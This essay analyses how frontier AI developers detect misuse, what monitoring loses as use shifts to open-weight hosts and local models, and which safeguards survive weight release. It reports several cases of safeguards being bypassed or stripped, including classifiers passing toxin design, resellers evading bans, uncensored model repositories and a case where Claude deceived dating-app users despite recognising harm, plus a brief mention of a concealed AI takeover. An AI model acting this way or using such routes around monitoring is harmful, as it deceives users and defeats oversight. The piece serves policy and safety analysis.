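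OpenRouter's removal of three hosts is the closest thing to a published enforcement record, but it concerned how the hosts treated customers' data, not what customers did with the models. Neither Together AI nor Fireworks appears to publish how many customers it has warned, suspended or reported for misuse, so outsiders can't tell how much hosted use anyone monitors.

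## What misuse monitoring does and what it loses when use moves

Frontier developers, unlike inference hosts, regularly publish reports on the misuse they catch. These reports give some idea of what monitoring achieves, and so of what could be lost as use moves elsewhere.

### How a frontier developer looks for misuse

Monitoring starts with the account. A developer can see where a customer connects from and which other accounts seem to belong to the same person. Anthropic may ask for proof of identity if it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale of Claude or use from a country where it doesn't offer Claude. It bans accounts that fail this check, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

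Classifiers screen individual requests and answers, and can block an exchange immediately. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research into mutations that help the chikungunya virus spread and escape the immune system. Such work can help with vaccine design, but it can also make a virus more dangerous, and a military institute was going to carry it out. Anthropic's investigators looked further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude.

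A single exchange often looks harmless, so investigators also search for patterns across many exchanges and accounts. On 11 September 2025, a group of news websites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic traced about 70 such sites to one account, which it linked to a French advertising agency. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, under the names of invented journalists.

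After identifying an operation, the developer bans the accounts it can link to the operation and uses the findings to improve its classifiers. It may also warn other companies or the authorities, and it receives warnings in return. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a fake grassroots campaign in Kenya. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that a tip from Meta led OpenAI to a user, probably Russian, who was placing articles on African news sites. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* also lists public information among the company's sources.

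Some of what developers learn from monitoring helps people who never use their models. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and classified the hackers' methods using a standard catalogue of attack techniques. It published part of the results in Verizon's yearly report on data breaches.

This system has a gap in its coverage of zero-retention customers, because investigators have no stored text to compare later. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, the operator returned within days. The platform's users also kept reaching Claude through companies with zero-retention arrangements.

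The checks are also stricter on some models than others. One researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher used only two of the company's weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that these models gave mainly clerical help. The checks therefore limited the help the researcher got from Claude but didn't end the project.

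### What the developers have caught

One of the largest frauds in Anthropic's report involved a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. The studio told users that everyone on the apps was human, but Claude ran about three in four profiles. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked with at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.4 million messages. Once users had used up an allowance, they had to pay to keep chatting.

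The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary roleplay app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money, so screening messages one at a time would probably have missed the fraud. In a few conversations, including some in which the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognised the harm in its written reasoning but still answered in character.

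OpenAI banned a network, very probably in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men and likely defrauded hundreds of victims a month. The scammers used ChatGPT to write to victims, to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and to produce daily reports on how much money they might still get from each target. One user asked for tax advice and listed their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI based its estimate of the damage on what the scammers typed, which it could not verify.

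Anthropic also banned 16 accounts belonging to two units that it links to Iran's security agencies. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many requests for help with surveillance software.

These cases show that monitoring finds some large operations, but not what share of misuse it finds. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel, and the 832 hacking accounts are only a subset of those it banned over the period. Calculating a detection rate would also require a count of undetected misuse.

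The numbers also don't measure how much harm the bans prevented. At least 25,000 people had talked with the dating personas before the ban. Anthropic can act earlier against propaganda campaigns, because it may see the operators planning and writing before anything appears on social media. Most of the articles on the fake news sites had attracted little attention when Anthropic banned the account behind them.

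The companies also have an interest in how these reports look. A long list of bans makes a developer seem vigilant, and Anthropic uses its report to accuse several Chinese competitors, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of secretly using Claude to train their own models. The accusations may well be correct, and for some cases Anthropic publishes technical details that other investigators can check, but it chooses which cases to include.

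### Offenders who use open-weight models

Some offenders already run models that no developer can monitor. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help.

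In other reports, this user described 300 people in one province working on such operations and wrote that teams there had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI could not confirm this. It learned of the claim only because the user asked ChatGPT to edit the reports, which an open-weight model could also have done.

In Mali, a consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to write software for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards across all three of the country's mobile networks. The finished system can produce a file on any phone number without a court order. It uses local models on the operator's premises, so when Anthropic banned the consultant, the design work on Claude ended but the system could keep running. Anthropic also found a Chinese defence researcher who was building software for attacks on air defences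 and ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude.

But many offenders go to some trouble to use closed models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups, both probably in China, that wrote propaganda with ChatGPT even though OpenAI doesn't allow access from there and capable Chinese models were free to download. OpenAI doesn't know why they chose an American model. Google reports that Xanthorox, a criminal service advertised as an independent model, relied on commercial ones.

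Offenders may stay with closed models for the same reasons other customers do, since these models are often better and don't require users to have their own hardware. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) finds that malicious users now seek anonymous access to the premium versions of leading models. A gang that hopes to extort a million dollars has a lot at stake in each attempt, so under the switching rule it should pay for the stronger model unless it expects the developer to refuse or catch it.

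Almost all of this evidence comes from companies' accounts of people who used their services. Offenders who do everything on a private machine don't appear in the companies' records, which therefore can't show how many have left. The records do show that some offenders who could leave have stayed, and that others combine several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already noted that a growing number of offenders appeared to use more than one model.

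Google discovered one case of misuse without seeing the offender's requests. Criminals planned a mass attack with a program that exploited an unknown flaw in a popular tool for managing computers. Google's analysts were convinced that an AI model had helped write the program, though probably not Google's Gemini, because it contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google alerted the tool's maker and may have prevented the attack. Google does not identify the model, which could have been open-weight or another company's closed model.

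### Counting what goes undetected

The effect of a shift on detection depends on where misuse takes place and how likely each place is to detect it:

share of misuse detected = sum over places of (share of misuse there × chance of detection there)

Nobody knows the real detection rates, so suppose that frontier developers detect 50% of the misuse on their services, hosts detect 10%, and nobody detects misuse of self-hosted models.

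| Misuse at frontier APIs | Misuse at hosts | Misuse of self-hosted models | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 41% |
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 37% |
| 20% | 30% | 50% | 13% |

In the first row, frontier developers catch half of 80%, or 40% of all misuse, and hosts catch another 1%.

Ordinary use doesn't appear in the formula, so if nine in ten ordinary users left the frontier APIs and every offender stayed, the share detected would still be 41%. If every ordinary user stayed but offenders moved as in the last row, the share would fall to 13%. Detection can therefore fall sharply after a shift too small to notice in the usage figures, and change little after a large one.

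At these rates, misuse that moves to a host is almost as likely to escape detection as misuse that moves to a private machine. But a host can improve its checks. If hosts detected 30% of misuse instead of 10%, the share detected in the second row would return to 41%. In the last row it would rise only from 13% to 19%, because half of that misuse happens on private machines, where no company can monitor it.

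Ordinary users who move could still make it easier for offenders to follow. Their money supports hosts and gives developers a reason to release better weights, and their demand encourages people to write programs that make local inference simple. This probably matters little to organised groups, which can already set up a model, but someone with little technical skill may commit fraud with a local model only once running one is as easy as installing a game.

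Offenders also differ in how easy they are to catch. Suppose half of the misuse at frontier APIs is careless, with an 80% chance of detection, and half is careful, with a 20% chance. The average is 50%, as before. If all the careful offenders in the first row moved to their own machines, the share detected would fall from 41% to 33%. If a random half of the offenders moved instead, it would fall to 21%. Careful offenders have the most reason to leave, so the actual loss may be smaller than the simple formula implies.

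But careful offenders may also do the most harm. Imagine 99 scams that cost their victims $10,000 each and one attack on a hospital group that costs $10 million, all carried out through frontier APIs whose providers detect half of all misuse. If only the hospital attacker moves to a private machine, the expected share of cases detected falls from 50% to 49.5%, but the expected share of losses that come from detected cases falls from 50% to 4.5%.

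The formula also assigns each operation to a single place, but many offenders use several models. If half of the self-hosted operations in the last row also sent some work to a frontier API, and the developer detected 30% of those, the overall detection rate would rise from 13% to 20.5%. OpenAI discovered the Chinese police operations this way. But a ban stops less when the offender has another model to fall back on, as the case in Mali shows.

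Offenders could even become easier to find if ordinary users leave. Suppose a service has 10 million users, of whom 1,000 are offenders, and its software flags half of the offenders and 1% of everyone else. Investigators then have about 100,500 flagged accounts, and only one in 200 belongs to an offender. If four in five ordinary users leave and the offenders stay, the software flags about 20,500 accounts, and one in 41 belongs to an offender. The same investigators could then examine each account more closely.

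### What the developer loses with its ordinary users

Even if every offender stayed, a developer that lost most of its ordinary users would know less about how people use AI. Anthropic argues that AI companies can see threats that governments cannot. It found about 35 separate biological research efforts in one search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had harmful uses.

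That knowledge depends on whether particular users stay. By contrast, a developer can learn a lot about problems among the general public from a sample. A fault that affects one user in 100,000 would turn up about 1,000 times among 100 million users and about 100 times among 10 million, so the developer could lose 90% of its users and still notice it.

A sample is a poor guide, however, if the people who leave differ from those who stay. Roleplay users on OpenRouter were among the first to move to open-weight models. If some people become dangerously attached to AI characters, frontier developers may now see fewer of them. Developers will probably still learn early about misuse that requires the newest capabilities, because at first only their models have those capabilities. They are more likely to miss cheap, high-volume misuse such as scam messages.

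#### Revenue for safety work

Frontier companies get most of their revenue from a few heavy spenders, so revenue should fall less than use. Many customers with simple needs could leave with little loss of revenue.

Some safety costs also fall when traffic falls. Suppose a company spends 2% of its $10 billion revenue on safety, with $100 million going to automatic screening and $100 million to investigators and research. It then loses 60% of its requests but only 20% of its revenue. At the same 2%, its safety budget falls to $160 million. If screening costs fall in line with requests, to $40 million, the company has $120 million left for investigators and research, $20 million more than before.

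The company might not keep spending 2%, though. Under pressure from investors or in a price war, managers may cut work that brings in no sales. But the same revenue pays for developing stronger models, which can create new dangers, so a fall in revenue isn't clearly bad for safety. This seems the weakest of the indirect losses, at least while customers with the most difficult work keep paying frontier prices.

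#### Corrections that reach fewer people

The most important indirect loss may be the ability to correct a model for everyone at once. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o, people who used its service got the older version back without doing anything. Someone running a faulty model on a laptop has to hear about the problem, download a replacement and choose to use it.

Suppose a developer's chatbot has 100 million users, half of them move to local copies of an open-weight model, and that model turns out to have a dangerous fault. If a fifth of those who moved install the corrected version within a month, 40 million people are still using the faulty one. If all 50 million had used the model through hosting companies instead, each host could have replaced it for all its customers, although some might have kept offering the old version because customers had built products around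 it.

Protecting children raises the same problem. A company that runs a chatbot can limit what children's accounts can do and tighten those limits for all of them within a day. A model on the family computer has no accounts unless someone adds them, so parents must set any limits themselves.

In these cases the person at risk is often an ordinary user, so the lesson of the detection formula doesn't apply. A teenager who moves to a model without safeguards loses protection even if every criminal stays on a frontier API. The teenager may not have chosen to move. When a company that sells a personal assistant switches from a Google model to a cheaper DeepSeek one, all its users move too, and most will probably never know.

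Central control can also spread a fault quickly. The flattering version of GPT-4o reached the public through the same kind of update that later removed it. People running their own copy of another model were unaffected and could test a new version before adopting it. Self-hosting therefore protects users from bad updates but delays good ones. It is probably better suited to a company with staff who can test models than to a family.

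### The case against relying on monitoring

Critics can use the developers' own reports to argue that people would lose little without monitoring. The Chinese campaign against Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help, and the operator of the chikungunya platform returned within days of a ban. In one case of surveillance by Chinese security agencies, Claude complied with requests over many sessions without any intervention.

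Anthropic doubts that classifiers can handle the hardest cases. Two researchers used Claude to design or redesign toxins, and Anthropic's biology classifier mostly let them continue. Anthropic had built the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, but these projects involved new substances that might become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for vetted users.

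Monitoring still has some value despite these failures. A refusal that sends an offender to a weaker model can slow the offender's work or lower its quality, and even brief access to an offender's messages can reveal an operation that nobody knew about. But the failures mean that the 50% detection rate in the example could be far too high. If frontier developers catch only 10% of misuse, moving all misuse to private machines would reduce detection by at most 10 percentage points.

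Monitoring also intrudes on people who have done nothing wrong. In the example with 10 million users, 199 of every 200 flagged accounts belong to innocent people, and employees may read some of their conversations. Anthropic examined in detail the unpublished research of the biologists in its report. It withheld their names because they are working scientists and it does not claim they meant any harm.

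A company can end up monitoring people who never chose its service. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days while telling the customers they were using its own Kimi model. One engineer's requests contained working passwords for several large Chinese companies. Another user, probably linked to the Chinese military, asked for an analysis of one person's movements across hundreds of security cameras. By reading such requests, Anthropic discovered a surveillance operation, but it also saw passwords the engineer had never agreed to share with it.

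A third objection is that monitoring gives a few companies power over what everyone else may do with AI. They write the rules, decide who has broken them and can cut a customer off. They may also have an interest in the outcome. One of the Chinese groups that OpenAI banned in 2026 was posing as ordinary Americans and spreading complaints that data centres raise electricity bills. The deception was a good reason for the ban, but OpenAI depends on data centres, so it also had a stake in the debate.

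*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, warns that open models undermine most of the defences frontier companies propose. But its author also values open models as "one of the few checks and balances" on the power of those who control the strongest AI, and doesn't want governments to regulate them today.

The essay also considers what might replace the lost monitoring. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, told the essay's author that much stronger AI systems working with American intelligence agencies would probably catch terrorists who used an open-weight model. The author replies that this would require worldwide surveillance of people who use open models. No country could impose that alone, the author argues, and it could not be ready in time. If governments did try it, people who had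 left frontier services for privacy could be watched more closely than before.

The strength of the argument about power depends partly on who gains from unmonitored models. A dissident can use one without an American company or a government reading the requests. Security services can do the same, and the system in Mali already uses local models to monitor a whole country's phones.

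## What still protects people when capable models can be downloaded

Some kinds of misuse take a more capable model than others, just as some ordinary work does. A cheap open-weight model is good enough to write scam messages, so a fraudster who uses a frontier API for them could switch at any time. Breaking into a well-defended company may still take the strongest closed models, which attackers can use only through a service where the developer can watch for misuse. They will no longer need that service once an open-weight model is good enough for the job.

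The think tank CNAS (2026) recommends judging the danger of Chinese AI systems by what they can do, not just by how far they trail American ones. The same reasoning applies to open-weight models from any country. A model a year behind the frontier can still be dangerous if the best models of a year ago could do serious harm.

Some offenders stay on monitored services even when they could leave. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria were using AI, mostly closed models, to plan attacks. But after an open-weight model reaches the threshold, monitoring can catch only the offenders who stay.

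### The head start in hacking

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and others requiring an expert. It also had them attack simulated company networks, including one attack with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the 32-step attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.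 The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the tests don't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-defended company.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a similar estimate in October for a newer model, GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. It placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes.

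AISI warned that its figures might not predict how soon open-weight models would match two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

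At least part of that jump seems to have reached open-weight models quickly. In September, an American frontier developer reported that Z.AI's newest open-weight model could build complete attack programs about as well as Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes this finding in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The developer competes with Z.AI and may want lawmakers to worry, but the five-month gap is within AISI's range.

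AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders who can use the strongest closed models, or at least learn what those models can do, have until an open-weight model catches up to fix their weaknesses. After that:

time exposed = time defenders need − lag

Defenders finish in time if their fixes take less time than the lag between frontier models and downloadable ones. A software company that can fix its product and update every customer within two months has time to spare. A hospital that needs 18 months to replace an old computer system is exposed for ten months if the lag is eight months, the middle of AISI's range for 2025, and for twelve and a half months if the lag is five and a half months, the middle of the newer range.

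A determined attacker may not have to wait even that long, because a weaker model can sometimes match a stronger one if it uses more computing power on each answer or has better software around it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes this point. It cites an experiment in which a model with only 4 billion weights performed as well as OpenAI's o3-mini by combining many attempts. AISI also thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to improve their results.

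### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

A developer can remove documents on dangerous subjects from the training data. Someone who later strips out the model's refusals gains little, because the model never learned the dangerous material. This protection holds wherever the model runs, including on a private laptop.

Tests of filtering in biology are encouraging. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which it greatly reduced what models knew about biological dangers. Tse and colleagues report that filtered models resist harmful fine-tuning far better than models given safeguards only after training, and do just as well on unrelated tasks. One filtering system needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

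Filtering doesn't always work, and researchers who studied it in OpenAI's gpt-oss found it ineffective. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can build lasting protection when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a narrow topic or a general tendency, such as a willingness to answer harmful requests. They also find that results are hard to compare because developers often don't disclose how much data they removed.

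A filtered model can still work with dangerous information that a user gives it. Filtering therefore protects less against people who already have that information than against people who would have needed the model to provide it.

Filtering is harder for hacking than for biology. The knowledge that helps someone attack a program also helps its owner find and fix the flaws, and Casper and colleagues list separating the two uses as an unsolved problem. A developer that removed everything about software flaws would probably end up with a worse programming model, and programming is one of the main things customers pay for. So filtering looks least promising for hacking, which is also the dangerous ability where researchers have best documented how quickly open-weight models catch up.

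It also protects people only if every developer of a capable open-weight model does it, because an offender needs just one model that learned the dangerous material.

### Training a model to resist alteration

Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests, but other people can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing and share the result. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) identified 8,608 online repositories of models that people had apparently altered to weaken their safety limits. In tests, 20 altered models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unaltered models.

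Some altered models with 14 billion weights complied as readily as models with 70 billion, but larger models can still be more dangerous because they can usually give better help. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing the safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models. The House committees put the cost of removing the safeguards from Z.AI's newest model at a few thousand dollars.

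Some capable models rarely refuse harmful requests, even before anyone modifies them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by SaferAI, a safety organisation, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking test on it. Another organisation, FAR.AI, found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the companies can fix these models for all users.

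Some researchers are trying to build safeguards that would take almost as much work to remove as training the model again. Others are trying to remove dangerous knowledge from trained models. According to Tse and colleagues, these removal methods have so far tended to hide the knowledge rather than erase it, and other researchers have recovered it with a little further training. Some tests have also made such safeguards look more durable than they were.

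Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removal expensive. But this works only if nobody who can afford to remove the safeguards is willing to share the altered model. If a skilled team spends $1 million removing them and 10,000 people download the result, the cost comes to $100 per person, and the team may well give the model away.

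A newer idea is to train a model so that selected abilities sit in separate parts, which the developer can leave out when it publishes the weights. Anthropic and the company AE Studio have worked on this, but researchers have so far shown it only at small scale. If it worked on large models, a developer could offer the dangerous abilities to vetted customers on its own service and publish the rest of the model.

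### Releasing weights in stages

A developer can also delay publishing the weights while a smaller group tests the model. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, citing the risk that people could misuse its abilities. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then opened access more widely through its service, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

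Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, propose three levels of risk for deciding whether to release a model. A developer would publish a model in the green zone, restrict access to it or release it in stages in the yellow zone, and suspend its release in the red zone. They recommend setting the limits lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer can't step in after release. They also want developers to assess what a well-funded team could make the model do after altering it, since the altered model may be much more dangerous than the version the developer tested.

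Staged release gives defenders more time to prepare. If vetted defenders get a model three months before its weights are published, a hospital that uses those months well is exposed for three months less. But this works only until another developer publishes an equally capable model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

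No government seems to have closed that gap. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of frontier models apparently leaves out open-weight ones, and that Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. The EU's Code of Practice, also voluntary, encourages developers of open-weight models to focus on safeguards and documentation before release, because they can hardly monitor use afterwards. Z.AI published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 in June but released GLM-5.3 in stages in August, and it could change its practice again just as quickly.

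The total risk from downloadable models can keep growing even if each release adds little. Developers often defend a release by arguing that similar models are already available. Each of them can be right that their own release adds little risk if every new model is only slightly more capable than the last one anybody published. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing the overall trend as well as each release.

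### Tracing altered copies

Researchers can sometimes trace an altered model to its original, and developers can hide identifying marks in the weights. These methods help investigators after an incident and help websites recognise altered copies, but they don't stop anyone from using a copy, and someone with enough skill can defeat them. A developer can also mark the text or images its service produces as AI-made, but a person running an open-weight model can leave the marks out.

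Tracing could be useful because most downloads of altered models come from a few uploaders. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that 20 uploaders accounted for nearly 86% of them. A site such as Hugging Face could in principle stop most downloads by closing those 20 accounts, but somebody would almost certainly upload the same models again, and copies already downloaded would keep working. Closing the accounts might still put off casual users who wouldn't know where else to look.

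Websites also have trouble passing on a developer's rules. Tse and colleagues note that when people alter a model and upload it again, the original restrictions on its use often go missing. Later users may not know what the developer forbade.

### Duties for hosts and cloud companies

Altering a model doesn't affect checks that run outside it. An inference host can screen requests to a model that no longer refuses anything, just as it can for the original. This matters because most of the traffic at Fireworks, one such host, already goes to models that customers have customised.

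In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) lists 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI while people are using it, and judges that 15 already have a basis in commercial products. Ansari rated whether the technology exists, not whether it is good enough for regulators to rely on. A second rater checked seven of the 20 and gave five the same rating.

Most of these methods assume that the company running the model cooperates and that the user has limited skill and resources. Ansari considers none of them adequate against a government that runs its own AI service. The ratings are based on four large providers' products, and Ansari treats models on people's own machines as a gap in coverage.

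Hosts could first be required to check who their customers are, as banks must. Ansari describes proposals to require this of companies that rent out computing power, but they were designed for training, where a few large customers rent many chips for a long time. Someone using a finished model may send thousands of small, automated requests through a reseller, so the host may not know who the real user is. A workable rule might require hosts to identify heavy users, screen requests on the most dangerous subjects and report serious misuse. Existing laws offer little to build on. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies its extra duties for powerful models based on the computing power used to train them and doesn't count the computing power used to run them.

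A cloud company that only rents out computers can't easily screen what customers ask a model to do, but it can check who the customers are. These checks would cover many people who want to use the strongest open-weight models, since few own the data-centre hardware needed to run Kimi K3. They would miss people who run a model on their own hardware, such as two Mac Studios, and will cover fewer users as smaller models improve.

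| Safeguard | At an inference host | On a rented machine | On the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Works | Works | Works |
| Trained refusals | Work until someone alters the model | Work until someone alters the model | Work until someone alters the model |
| Staged release | Delays misuse | Delays misuse | Delays misuse |
| Tracing | Host can reject known altered copies | Helps mainly after an incident | Helps mainly after an incident |
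| Screening of requests | Works if the host does it | Rarely possible | Not possible |
| Identity checks and bans | Work | Work | Not possible |
| Stronger defences in society | Work | Work | Work |

Duties on hosts in one country would push some offenders to hosts in another, or to their own machines. Hosts already seem to leave most people who want altered models to run them themselves. In October 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter. NEAR AI later advertised such models, which suggests that some hosts see a market in them. A duty to screen requests would probably make that market less attractive.

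Ansari points out that checking individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than checking who is training a model. A rule that made inference hosts store more text would also give thieves more to steal in leaks like those at hosts in 2026. A host could limit that danger by storing only suspicious requests, though it would then miss some attacks spread over many requests.

### Defences that work wherever the model runs

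Once a bank fixes a flaw in its software, attackers can no longer exploit it, whether they planned the attack with Claude or with a model running on a laptop. This is the main advantage of strengthening society's defences. For biology, Tse and colleagues mention requiring companies that make DNA to order to check each sequence for danger. For scams and propaganda, they recommend teaching people to check what they read.

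Governments have started to put more weight on such measures. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep AI's most powerful hacking abilities out of the wrong hands.

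Open-weight models can help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

Many organisations have nobody who could put a new model to work in the middle of an attack, as Hugging Face's engineers can. Over a few days in September and October 2026, attackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to press reports cited by the House committees, the attackers used an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If large banks were unprepared, small hospitals and local governments probably are too.

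The problem could be worse in biology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that capable models may help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. A defence that takes two years can't be ready within a six-month lag. Society would have to build it before any model could help make such a weapon, or rely on safeguards that keep that ability out of open-weight models.

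### The dispute over open weights

Kimi K3's release in July 2026 started a political fight over these questions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model unsettled Silicon Valley because it nearly matched American frontier models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered sanctions on Chinese developers that it accused of copying American models.

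On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging the US government not to restrict open weights. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Nvidia, Google, OpenAI, Fireworks and Together AI. The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and free customers from depending on one supplier. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but think defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They also warn that relying on a few closed models would expose everyone to the same failures, and compare open weights to open-source software, which became more secure because many people could inspect it.

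The comparison with open-source software does not hold for misuse. Most users fix a flaw in their software because it puts them in danger, but someone who wants to use an open-weight model for an attack has no reason to install a safer version. Many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or software for open-weight models, so they gain from wide use. Their argument about competition and control is much stronger than their argument about safety.

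Amodei made a similar distinction three days later, writing for Anthropic, which hadn't signed the letter. Amodei agreed with much of it and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but doubted that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei opposes a ban and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips out of China and stop companies from copying closed models on a large scale.

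Critics suspect that such rules would protect Anthropic's business. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, is among those who warn of regulatory capture, in which rules meant to improve safety help the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Even a fair test could have this effect. If it found a dangerous ability in two equally capable models, the closed one could still be sold behind a classifier, while the developer of the open-weight one might have no lasting safeguard. Testing would then, in effect, ban the most capable open-weight models.

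That is a serious drawback, but the tests could still be right about the danger. Governments could reduce the risk of capture by giving the testing to an independent body and publishing the thresholds in advance. The tests would also have to be global, as Amodei acknowledges, and that is a harder problem. If China didn't take part, American developers would hold back models while equally capable Chinese ones could still be downloaded.

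In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the writer Scott Alexander argues for waiting before trying to restrict open weights. People resist preparing for disasters but react strongly after a small one, so he thinks a campaign now would fail and use up the political goodwill of people worried about AI. He expects hacking with open-weight models to do visible damage, and governments to act long before it becomes catastrophic. He expects the same of bioterrorism, because AI will make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. Waiting would also let people keep a form of AI that they can own. Alexander makes an exception for a superintelligent AI seizing power, since it would hide its intentions until it was ready.

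Alexander also states the strongest objection, which is that bioterrorism may be too rare, and AI progress too fast, to provide a warning. A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. If attacks happen at random at an average rate of r a year, and T years pass between the first modest increase in danger and a catastrophic one, then:

chance of at least one warning = 1 − e^(−rT)

If attacks happen once every two years on average, the chance of at least one during a six-month gap is only 22%, but at ten attacks a year it is 99%. Alexander thinks AI would make attacks more frequent and more deadly, and that hacking alone would alarm governments.

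For waiting to work, the warning also has to come before someone publishes a model capable of the worst attacks, because nobody can take back published weights. And a warning about hacking might not lead governments to act on biological risks. The bank attacks in South Korea look like the kind of early shock that Alexander describes. But seven weeks later, the main proposal from the two House committees was to limit American use of Chinese models, which wouldn't stop anyone from releasing one.

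The committees' chairs compare those models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small American phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs expect AI models to be harder to remove, because companies can rename them and build them into other products.

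Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairs make 12 recommendations. The recommendations would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The chairs also want a standard for recording where a model came from, a list of the AI models inside each product, and an American programme to build open-weight models.

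Amodei had already made the best argument against limits of this kind. Legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning cyberattacks or biological attacks, so stopping them from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, but it would protect American AI companies from competition. The argument is more credible because his own company, Anthropic, would benefit from that protection.

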